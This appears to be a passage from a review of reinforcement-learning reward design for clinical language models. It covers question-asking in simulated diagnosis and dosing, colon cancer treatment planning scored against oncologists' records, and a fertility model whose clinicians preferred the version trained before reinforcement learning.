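| Alarming | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0 | −0.030 |

The alarming answer makes an emergency four times as likely but receives no reward, because it only rearranges the same three probabilities. A relevant question still earns a reward when averaged over all possible answers. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge, though, that reducing uncertainty is not the same as improving the decision, and suggest that later work could reward questions for how likely they are to change the best action.

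Credit-assignment GRPO sums the credits for the questions in a dialogue and adds the total to the reward for the whole dialogue. This total equals the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Every question in the dialogue then gets the same advantage, whether it was useful or wasted, so despite its name the method doesn't assign credit to individual questions during the update.

A third method splits asking and acting into two phases, each with its own updates. In one phase, the policy can only ask questions and is rewarded for collecting findings that reveal the hidden condition. In the other, it chooses an action based on those findings and receives the value of that action as its reward.

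### Results on diagnosis

The researchers tested every policy with the original reward, without the extra credit. They counted a case as solved if at least one of 12 sampled dialogues scored within 0.03 of the best strategy.

| Training | Score, all cases | Score, high-risk cases | Moderate cases solved | High-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 1 of 2 | 2.5 |
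| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1 of 2 in two runs, 0 in the third | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 1 of 2 in all three runs | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 2 of 2 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 1 of 2 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average score while the policy asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk cases.

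Credit for informative questions helped most with the 35 moderate cases, raising the number solved from about 13 to 23. The overall score rose only slightly, and the ranges of the two methods' runs overlapped. On high-risk cases, the credit only brought the score back to the untrained model's level. The policy asked between 1.1 and 1.5 questions in those cases, so it still acted too early in emergencies.

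The diagnostic test set has only two high-risk cases, so one patient could change any high-risk figure in the table. Murphy and Saenz ran the outcome-only and credit versions three times each on this task, but all their other results come from a single run.

Training in separate phases produced the best high-risk score at step 40, but the researchers chose that checkpoint using the test cases, which inflates the score. By step 60 the advantage had disappeared and the policy was asking even more questions. It also questioned patients with nothing seriously wrong for too long, and the share of these cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%.

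No version handled the emergencies reliably. The best high-risk score was 0.248, while admitting the patient after one question scores 0.17 and the best strategy scores 0.83.

### How much credit to give

The dosing task was run with different values of λ. A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33, so λ has to be at least 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09, for the credit to offset the penalty for asking it. The best strategy uses about 2.8 questions.

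| Training | Score, all cases | Score, high clotting risk | Questions per case | Dialogues with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Outcome only | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 | 91% |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.825 | 1.2 | 93% |
| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 0.556 | 2.7 | 62% |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 0.446 | 4.1 | 31% |

As the arithmetic predicts, 0.03 was too weak to encourage questions and 0.2 led to too many. Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best calibrated because the average number of questions it produced is close to the ideal. But few individual dialogues may be close to it, because the policy asked only one question in 62% of them and so must have averaged more than five in the rest, out of six possible findings.

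The version with λ = 0.03 had the highest scores for patients overall and for those at high risk of clots. The researchers reject it because it chose strong treatment based on little information, which can harm patients who bleed easily. They therefore favor λ = 0.1 for how its policy makes decisions, even though its outcomes were worse. Asking questions can also improve scores less in this task, where the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075.

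### Models already trained by example

For medication refills, Murphy and Saenz fine-tuned the policy on 800 example dialogues before reinforcement learning. Seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk.

| Training | Score, all cases | Score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Examples, then outcome only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
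| Examples, then credit for informative questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The examples taught the policy to ask more questions, which helped in high-risk cases but was wasteful in easy ones. Reinforcement learning then reduced the number of questions and raised the average score, but high-risk performance fell below the untrained model's. The credit delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the version with credit still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases, compared with −0.007 for the outcome-only version.

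They also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for cases missing from the examples. When they removed every high-risk case from the diagnosis examples, the policy never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reward. When they kept 30% of those cases, the policy chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled dialogues. Its average score on 14 high-risk test cases was −0.285, although it solved each case at least once in 12 tries.

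That average rose to 0.092 after further training with credit for questions, but the policy then solved only 14% of the high-risk cases within 12 tries. With separate phases, the average was 0.040 and the policy solved 36%. Murphy and Saenz conclude that neither method closed the gap. But a real patient gets only one consultation, so the rise in the average matters more than the drop in cases solved within 12 tries. Both policies became less harmful in emergencies but did not learn to treat them properly, and both did worse on patients overall.

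Doctors didn't check the values assigned to the actions, and real patients give vague or mistaken answers. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how rewards change a small model's questioning, but little about how safe such a model would be in a clinic.

### Evidence from larger studies

Outcome-only training gives similar results on a larger test set. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to judge how strongly published research links a gene to a disease. The trained model reads abstracts and decides which articles to send to each of six specialist models, which each look for one kind of evidence. Expert curators had already recorded the evidence in each article, so a program could compare the trained model's checks with their records.

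On 220 test cases, outcome-only training raised the share of correct classifications from 19.5% to 73.2%, but the share of cases in which the policy made exactly the right checks fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. Adding a process reward for overlap with the experts' checks raised that second share to 45.5% and left accuracy at 73.2%. The policy could evidently classify cases correctly without making the right checks, so rewarding accuracy alone did little to encourage them.

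In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2026) rewarded complete consultations of up to 60 messages. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a far more capable model than MedGemma-4B, on about 57,000 scenarios in which a language model played the patient. The reward covered six areas, including diagnosis, management and how completely the model screened for problems, with penalties for safety failures. With patients who were difficult or tried to mislead it, the trained model's diagnostic accuracy was 88%, up from 81%, and it missed 31% fewer warning signs. Clinicians preferred it to the original model in 87.6% of 97 cases and judged its information gathering more complete in 90.7%.

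These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model ask too few questions. The two studies differ in model, reward and training data, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results.

### Colon cancer: rewards from recorded decisions

Murphy and Saenz could assign a value to every action because they had invented the patients. For a real patient with colon cancer, several treatments may be reasonable, and the choice depends on the tumor and the patient's fitness and wishes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) built a reward for treatment planning from the decisions of oncologists at the University of California, San Francisco.

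The team selected 950 patients who had received chemotherapy and whose notes recorded a definite first treatment, and excluded anyone in a clinical trial. GPT-5.2 extracted the treatment, the doctor's reasons and the facts behind them from each patient's notes, and these became the reference for that patient. It also turned the earlier medical history into a searchable record that was supposed to exclude the treatment plan. The team used 665 patients for training, 143 for choosing checkpoints and 142 for testing.

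The policy starts with a one-line summary and has five turns. On each turn it can request several recorded facts, such as the stage of the cancer or the result of a kidney test, or it can recommend a treatment and finish. A small model finds the entry in the record that best matches each request. It always returns an entry, even if the record doesn't contain the requested fact, so the policy may receive a different fact from the one it requested.

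At the end, GPT-5.2 compares the whole dialogue with the reference and gives three scores from 0 to 5:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{information}} + r_{\text{treatment}} + r_{\text{reasoning}}}{15} - 0.2\,[\text{format error}] - 0.4\,[\text{no recommendation}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the problem occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is hybrid and multi-dimensional because fixed rules set the penalties and a model scores three qualities.

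| Part of the reward | What the scorer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the policy requested the facts that the notes cite | Whether the doctor needed all of them or relied on others |
| Treatment | Whether the drugs match the recorded ones or a known equivalent | Whether a different plan would have been as good or better |
| Reasoning | Whether the policy uses the facts as the doctor did | Whether the notes give the doctor's full reasons |
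| Penalties | Whether the policy followed the format and finished | |

Suppose the doctor chose FOLFOX, a common combination of chemotherapy drugs, and the policy recommends CAPOX, which replaces one infusion with tablets. The judge is instructed to treat the two as equivalent but to deduct slightly unless the policy justifies the change. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 would give a reward of 0.73. If the policy gathered the same information but ran out of turns, scores of 4, 0 and 2 would give 0.40, and the penalty would reduce the reward to 0.

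### Normalising each score separately

A dialogue that gathers the right facts and chooses the wrong drugs can get the same total as one that chooses the right drugs after asking almost nothing. To tell such dialogues apart, Chen and colleagues also trained with GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), the separate normalisation that Liu and colleagues proposed. For dialogue *j*, with components *c*, the advantage before the final rescaling is

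$$A_j = \sum_c \frac{r_{j,c} - \text{mean}_c}{\text{std}_c}$$

The table compares the two methods on four dialogues that all score 3 for reasoning and have no penalties. It leaves out the rescaling across the batch.

| Dialogue | Information | Treatment | Total with reasoning | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, wrong drugs | 4 | 1 | 8 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Thorough, wrong drugs | 4 | 1 | 8 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
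| Hasty, right drugs | 1 | 4 | 8 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Hasty, wrong drugs | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

As with the correct but unsafe answers earlier, the order depends on which quality splits the group more unevenly. Here, that quality is the choice of drugs.

Normalising each component separately also discards the weights in the formula. In the single total, a format error lowers the reward by as much as losing three points of clinical score, and a missing recommendation lowers it by as much as losing six. Chen and colleagues weighted all five components equally after normalising them, so a format error could change the policy as much as a wrong treatment.

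GDPO is also meant to make some groups count more than others. In Liu and colleagues' two-answer example, the better answer gets +1.41 for meeting both criteria and +0.71 for meeting one. Chen and colleagues updated the policy on one patient at a time, so the final rescaling covered a single group and would have removed that difference, leaving only the distinctions within the group.

In their tool-use experiment, Liu and colleagues tried a simpler fix, keeping the summed reward but not dividing by the standard deviation. The policy learned to choose the right tools, but none of its test answers were in the required format.

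Neither method identifies which question helped. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, points out that GDPO, like GRPO, gives a whole dialogue a single advantage. In the colon cancer study, if a dialogue ended well, training would make both a decisive request for a tumor marker and a redundant request for the patient's age more likely.

### A small model against GPT-5.2

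The main policy was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The team compared it with GPT-5.2, the strongest model available through its secure system, and sampled three dialogues for each of the 142 test patients.

| Model | Total reward | Information (of 5) | Treatment (of 5) | Reasoning (of 5) | Gave a recommendation | Requests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 9.0 |
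| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 4.3 |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 38.4 |

Both trained versions improved on all three clinical scores. Training with GRPO halved the number of requests, and the model still gathered more of the relevant facts. According to the paper's summary, the GDPO version also made fewer requests, but in the test it made more than the untrained model.

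The GDPO version's total was 19% higher than GPT-5.2's. About two-thirds of that lead comes from the penalty for not finishing, because GPT-5.2 ran out of turns in 17% of its dialogues. An unfinished dialogue also scores 0 for treatment under the judge's instructions. Among finished dialogues, the average treatment score would be about 3.5 for the GDPO version and 3.3 for GPT-5.2. The small model had learned the useful skill of deciding within five turns, but its choice of drugs was only slightly closer to the doctors' than GPT-5.2's was.

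GDPO did better than GRPO with two of the three starting models. With Qwen3.5-9B, the total was 0.343 for GDPO and 0.199 for GRPO. With GLM-4-9B, GRPO had the higher total, 0.531 to 0.511. The team trained each version once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In this study, GPT-5.2 wrote the references, scored the training dialogues, scored the test and was one of the models tested. It may have given higher scores to answers in its own style, and the trained policies had been trained on its scores. The researchers don't report how often doctors agreed with its scores.

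### Is matching past decisions good care?

Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. Their total reward was 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO version and 0.544 for GPT-5.2. For treatment, they scored 2.91 out of 5 and the GDPO version scored 3.38. The treatment score probably measures how well someone predicts what a particular doctor did, and the model had seen 665 examples from the same hospital. This is a more likely explanation for its higher score than that it plans treatment better than specialists do.

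Those examples may represent only a few doctors' habits. Three oncologists wrote the recorded plans for 103 of the 142 test patients, and the team split the data by patient, so the same doctors' decisions probably dominate the training set. Because every patient had received chemotherapy, a policy could also raise its score by learning which combinations the hospital uses most. Murphy and Saenz measured what the best fixed action would earn in each simulator. The colon cancer study has no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using each patient's details.

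The reward also doesn't match the instructions, which tell the model to choose a treatment based on US national guidelines, while the judge compares its choice with the doctor's. Chen and colleagues defend this by arguing that doctors often depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty. A model that hasn't been trained on local decisions may lose points for following its instructions.

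Some departures from guidelines are less defensible. *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 25% of patients with colorectal cancer receive a first treatment that conflicts with guidelines. Guidelines also change quickly. In 2024, 88 cancer guidelines had 241 updates, so an old record may show care that was good by a standard that no longer applies. A reward for matching the record reinforces justified exceptions, outdated treatments and mistakes equally. It doesn't use the patient's survival or side effects, and the records can't show what would have happened with another treatment.

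Lyu and colleagues trained GatorOnco from the same 8B Llama. It searches current guidelines as it plans. Its reward is gated, so the model gets credit for naming specific drugs only if it first identifies the right type of treatment. Five other oncologists at the same institution as the treating doctors then rated plans for 79 patients without knowing who or what had written them. GatorOnco's plans scored 4.09 out of 5 for correctness, and the doctors' recorded plans scored 4.11. Both scored 4.22 for safety.

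The oncologists who prepared GatorOnco's data recorded both the treatment each patient received and every type of treatment they would have considered. The model identified the full set correctly for 73 of the 79 patients. A reward based on such lists wouldn't penalize a policy for choosing a reasonable alternative, but it would still depend on the doctors' judgement.

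## A fertility-clinic model: higher accuracy and clinicians' preferences

The colon cancer reward scored a policy on how well it matched recorded decisions, but didn't measure whether specialists would prefer the resulting plans. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on fertility treatment, reported that reinforcement learning made a model more accurate, but that clinicians preferred the version from before that training. In September 2026, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) published a revised version that gives more detail and calls the clinical findings exploratory.

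### Five decisions for each patient

The team collected 19,800 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, and kept 8,201 after cleaning. Each record gives the woman's age, weight, hormone levels and years of infertility, with an ultrasound report and a medical history in free text. The model has to explain its reasoning and make five decisions:

- **Infertility type:** primary, secondary or other.
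- **Initial diagnosis:** the likely causes, in free text.
- **Treatment strategy:** one of 11 options. The main ones are in vitro fertilisation (IVF), intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which a single sperm goes directly into each egg, and genetic testing of embryos.
- **Stimulation regimen:** one of 12 drug schedules that make the ovaries mature several eggs at once.
- **Starting dose** of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates the ovaries, in international units (IU).

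Having clinicians write the reasoning for thousands of cases would have cost too much, so GPT-4o wrote it, guided by six examples from specialists. The team fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, on this reasoning and the recorded decisions.

They then tried three ways to improve the fine-tuned model. Two of them, DPO and GRPO, trained it on about 1,700 examples chosen to include rare treatments and cases it had got wrong. DPO taught it to prefer the recorded answer to its own, and GRPO sampled five answers per case and rewarded their accuracy. The third method, which involved no training, put treatment guidelines in the prompt and told the model to use them only when unsure.

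### A reward for matching the record

The GRPO reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{strategy}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

Each of the first three parts is 1 for a match with the record and 0 otherwise. The dose part is 1 within 25 IU of the recorded dose, 0.5 within 50 IU and 0 beyond that, because clinicians usually adjust the dose in steps of 25 IU.

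The preprint describes the weights as "determined empirically", but according to the published version, the team chose them on clinical grounds and didn't test alternatives. Strategy and regimen have the highest weights because they determine the course of treatment.

An answer with the right type and strategy, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 IU too high earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. An answer that matches the record on all four earns 1, even if its reasoning includes an invented breast cyst, as one answer's did in the study. The reward doesn't depend on the initial diagnosis, the reasoning or whether the parts of a plan suit each other.

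### A small gain in accuracy

The team tested all four versions on 821 patients whose records they had not used in training.

| Decision | Fine-tuned | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| **Average of these three** | **76.7%** | **75.0%** | **76.0%** | **77.1%** |
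| Diagnosis, at least one cause right | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Diagnosis, all causes right | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average dose error (IU) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy, but its lead over the fine-tuned model was less than half a point. Of the four decisions in the reward, it improved only the treatment strategy, by 2.7 points, and that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = .118). It did slightly worse on the regimen and the dose. Using the reward's weights, the changes in type, strategy and regimen add up to a gain of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was in complete diagnoses, which GPT-4o graded and the reward didn't include.

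Accuracy in choosing the regimen mostly reflects how common one regimen is. GRPO's macro F1, which gives all 12 regimens equal weight, was 6.9%. A model that always named the same regimen and was right 62% of the time would score about 6.4%.

GRPO also favored the most common treatment strategy. It correctly identified 25 more of the 483 standard IVF patients than the fine-tuned model did, but 9 fewer of the 96 standard ICSI patients. The choice of ICSI depends heavily on sperm quality, which appears only in the free text of these records.

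DPO was unstable. A second pass through its training data cut accuracy on the treatment strategy from 75% to 12%, so the team kept the version from the first pass.

### What two clinicians preferred

Two reproductive medicine specialists, who also co-authored the study, independently reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated the fine-tuned and GRPO versions from 1 to 5 on three qualities and noted any irrelevant or false content. They also chose the best response from these two and a third, which combined the recorded plan with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have recognised where some responses came from.

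| Clinicians' judgement | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (of 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | .21 |
| Reasoning (of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | .07 |
| Treatment feasibility (of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | .06 |
| Irrelevant or false content | 18.5% | 15.0% | not reported |
| Chosen as best of three | 51.2% | 26.2% | <.001 (head to head) |

The clinicians chose the recorded plan as best in the remaining 22.6% of cases.

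The preprint reported significant differences in reasoning and feasibility, with adjusted P values of .048 and .045, and didn't give the number of physicians who took part. The published version uses a test better suited to five-point ratings, and neither difference is significant under that test.

The overall choice was more lopsided, but it depended heavily on one clinician. In direct comparisons, one clinician preferred the fine-tuned model to GRPO 77.5% of the time, and the other only 54%. The first clinician's preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but two people who disagree this much can't show what fertility specialists in general would prefer.

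Their ratings agreed no better than chance. They gave the same score 41% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Of all scores, 62% were 4, 24% were 5 and 14% were 3. Two people scoring at random in those proportions would match 46% of the time and be within a point 93% of the time. The usual agreement statistic was 0.05 out of a possible 1, which Liu and colleagues argue is misleading when scores are so concentrated. They also report two alternatives, 0.26 and 0.32, which indicate modest agreement at best.

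### Possible reasons for the preference

The difference in accuracy gave the clinicians little reason to prefer either model. A 2.7-point gain in choosing the treatment strategy means about three more correct choices per 100 patients. The clinicians' preference probably came from something the accuracy score doesn't measure.

Liu and colleagues think the reward left out what clinicians value. GRPO didn't reward the model for preserving the reasoning it had learned from examples, so the reasoning could get worse as the decisions improved. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team didn't train a version with a reward for reasoning. Some qualities also improved even though the reward left them out. Complete diagnoses became more common, and false content became slightly less common.

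Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, trained psychiatric models with a reward model that scores clinical accuracy, clarity and coherence. Their largest model's accuracy on difficult exam questions rose from 28.3% to 32.4%. Three blinded clinicians compared its explanations with the original model's on 521 questions. They found the trained model's writing clearer in 64% of cases, and found that it made fewer clinical errors in 49% and more in 22%. Accuracy and clinicians' ratings can therefore improve together. But the clinicians didn't rate a model trained for accuracy alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the broader reward was responsible for the better ratings. The clinicians also used the same criteria as the reward model.

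Clinicians also preferred the trained model in Google's ResidencyRL, by Liévin and colleagues, judging its management plan more appropriate in 75% of cases. The reward in ResidencyRL likewise covered more than accuracy.

Another possibility is that persuasive explanations swayed the raters. Their feasibility scores hardly depended on whether a plan matched the record. For the fine-tuned model, plans with exactly the recorded dose averaged 4.23 and the others 4.19. For GRPO, the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. Matching the recorded regimen or strategy made almost as little difference.

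Supporting material can influence doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians resisted a model's wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one. However, a citation differs from fluent reasoning, and both fertility models wrote explanations in the same format.

The feasibility scores would look the same if the recorded plan were only one of several good ones. A review, *Assessment indicators of ovarian response during controlled ovarian stimulation*, describes the choice of starting dose as "predominantly subjective". For a common type of regimen, it gives a range of 150 to 225 IU for women with a normal expected response. If the recorded dose is 150 IU and the policy recommends 225 IU, both are within that range, but the policy receives no reward for the dose.

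The study can't show whether clinicians were swayed by persuasive explanations or saw the models' plans as acceptable alternatives to the recorded ones, because either would make their ratings independent of the record. Either would also help explain why they so seldom chose the recorded plan, which would earn the full reward by definition. It is less likely that they simply liked GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o also drafted the reasoning for the recorded plan. To test the two possibilities, researchers could ask clinicians to rate the decisions without the reasoning, or attach the same reasoning to different plans. Specialists could also list every acceptable plan before seeing the models' answers, much as GatorOnco's oncologists did for cancer treatment.

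The small sample explains why the rating differences are uncertain, but it doesn't explain the first clinician's strong preference. The records and both raters also came from a single hospital, so the accuracy scores and preferences may not hold at a clinic with different practices.

### What clinicians notice that a model grader can miss

Clinicians can catch errors that a language model overlooks. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), the same team had DeepSeek-R1 explain the recorded decisions for 200 fertility patients, using three prompts. One had no examples, one had five brief examples chosen at random, and one had six detailed ones chosen to cover different treatments. Two blinded clinicians and GPT-4o then scored the explanations using the same criteria.

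| Clinical accuracy of the reasoning (of 5) | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Random examples | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Selected examples | 4.18 | 3.98 |

GPT-4o gave nearly every explanation a 4, while the clinicians clearly preferred those written with the selected examples. In one case, both partners carried a variant that had caused abnormal brain development in an earlier pregnancy, and their embryos needed genetic testing. When given no examples or random ones, the model concluded that standard IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal. The clinicians recognised this as a mistake, because the clinic needs ICSI to keep stray DNA from contaminating the test.

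This result comes from one grader with one prompt, and newer models may do better. The study also doesn't fully validate the reasoning used to train the fertility model, because GPT-4o wrote that reasoning, whereas the clinicians checked explanations written by DeepSeek-R1.

Asking clinicians for an overall preference doesn't guarantee that they will scrutinise answers this way. Judges in the rubric experiments also reached different verdicts depending on whether they scored separate criteria or the whole answer. In the main fertility study, the two raters flagged false or irrelevant content in 67 of their 400 judgements and later classed 10 of these as potentially unsafe, but fewer than 0.3% of their scores for diagnosis, reasoning and feasibility were below 3. A preference reward model trained on such overall judgements could learn to tolerate the same faults.

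### Preference is not a patient outcome

Neither the accuracy score nor the clinicians' preference shows which plan would have led to a healthy birth. The study compared the model's decisions with what doctors had prescribed, not with what happened to the patients. A plan that two specialists like could still produce too few eggs, or overstimulate the ovaries and make the patient seriously ill.

*Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did follow patients' outcomes, using a dosing tool that is not a language model. It compared 119 women whose clinicians used the tool with 119 similar women whose clinicians relied on experience. Women in the tool group received 27 IU more gonadotropin per day, which exceeds the 25 IU difference allowed for full marks in the fertility model's reward. Live birth rates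 were almost equal, at 49.6% with the tool and 50.4% without it. In the tool group, 46% of women had all their embryos frozen for reasons other than genetic testing, mostly to prevent overstimulation, compared with 34% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance.

These results don't show that the two approaches are equally good. The confidence interval runs from 13.5 fewer live births per 100 women with the tool to 11.9 more. Different clinicians also treated the two groups, so differences in skill could have hidden an effect of the tool or looked like one. Even a randomised trial would need about 1,600 women in each group to reliably detect a difference of five live births per 100 women.
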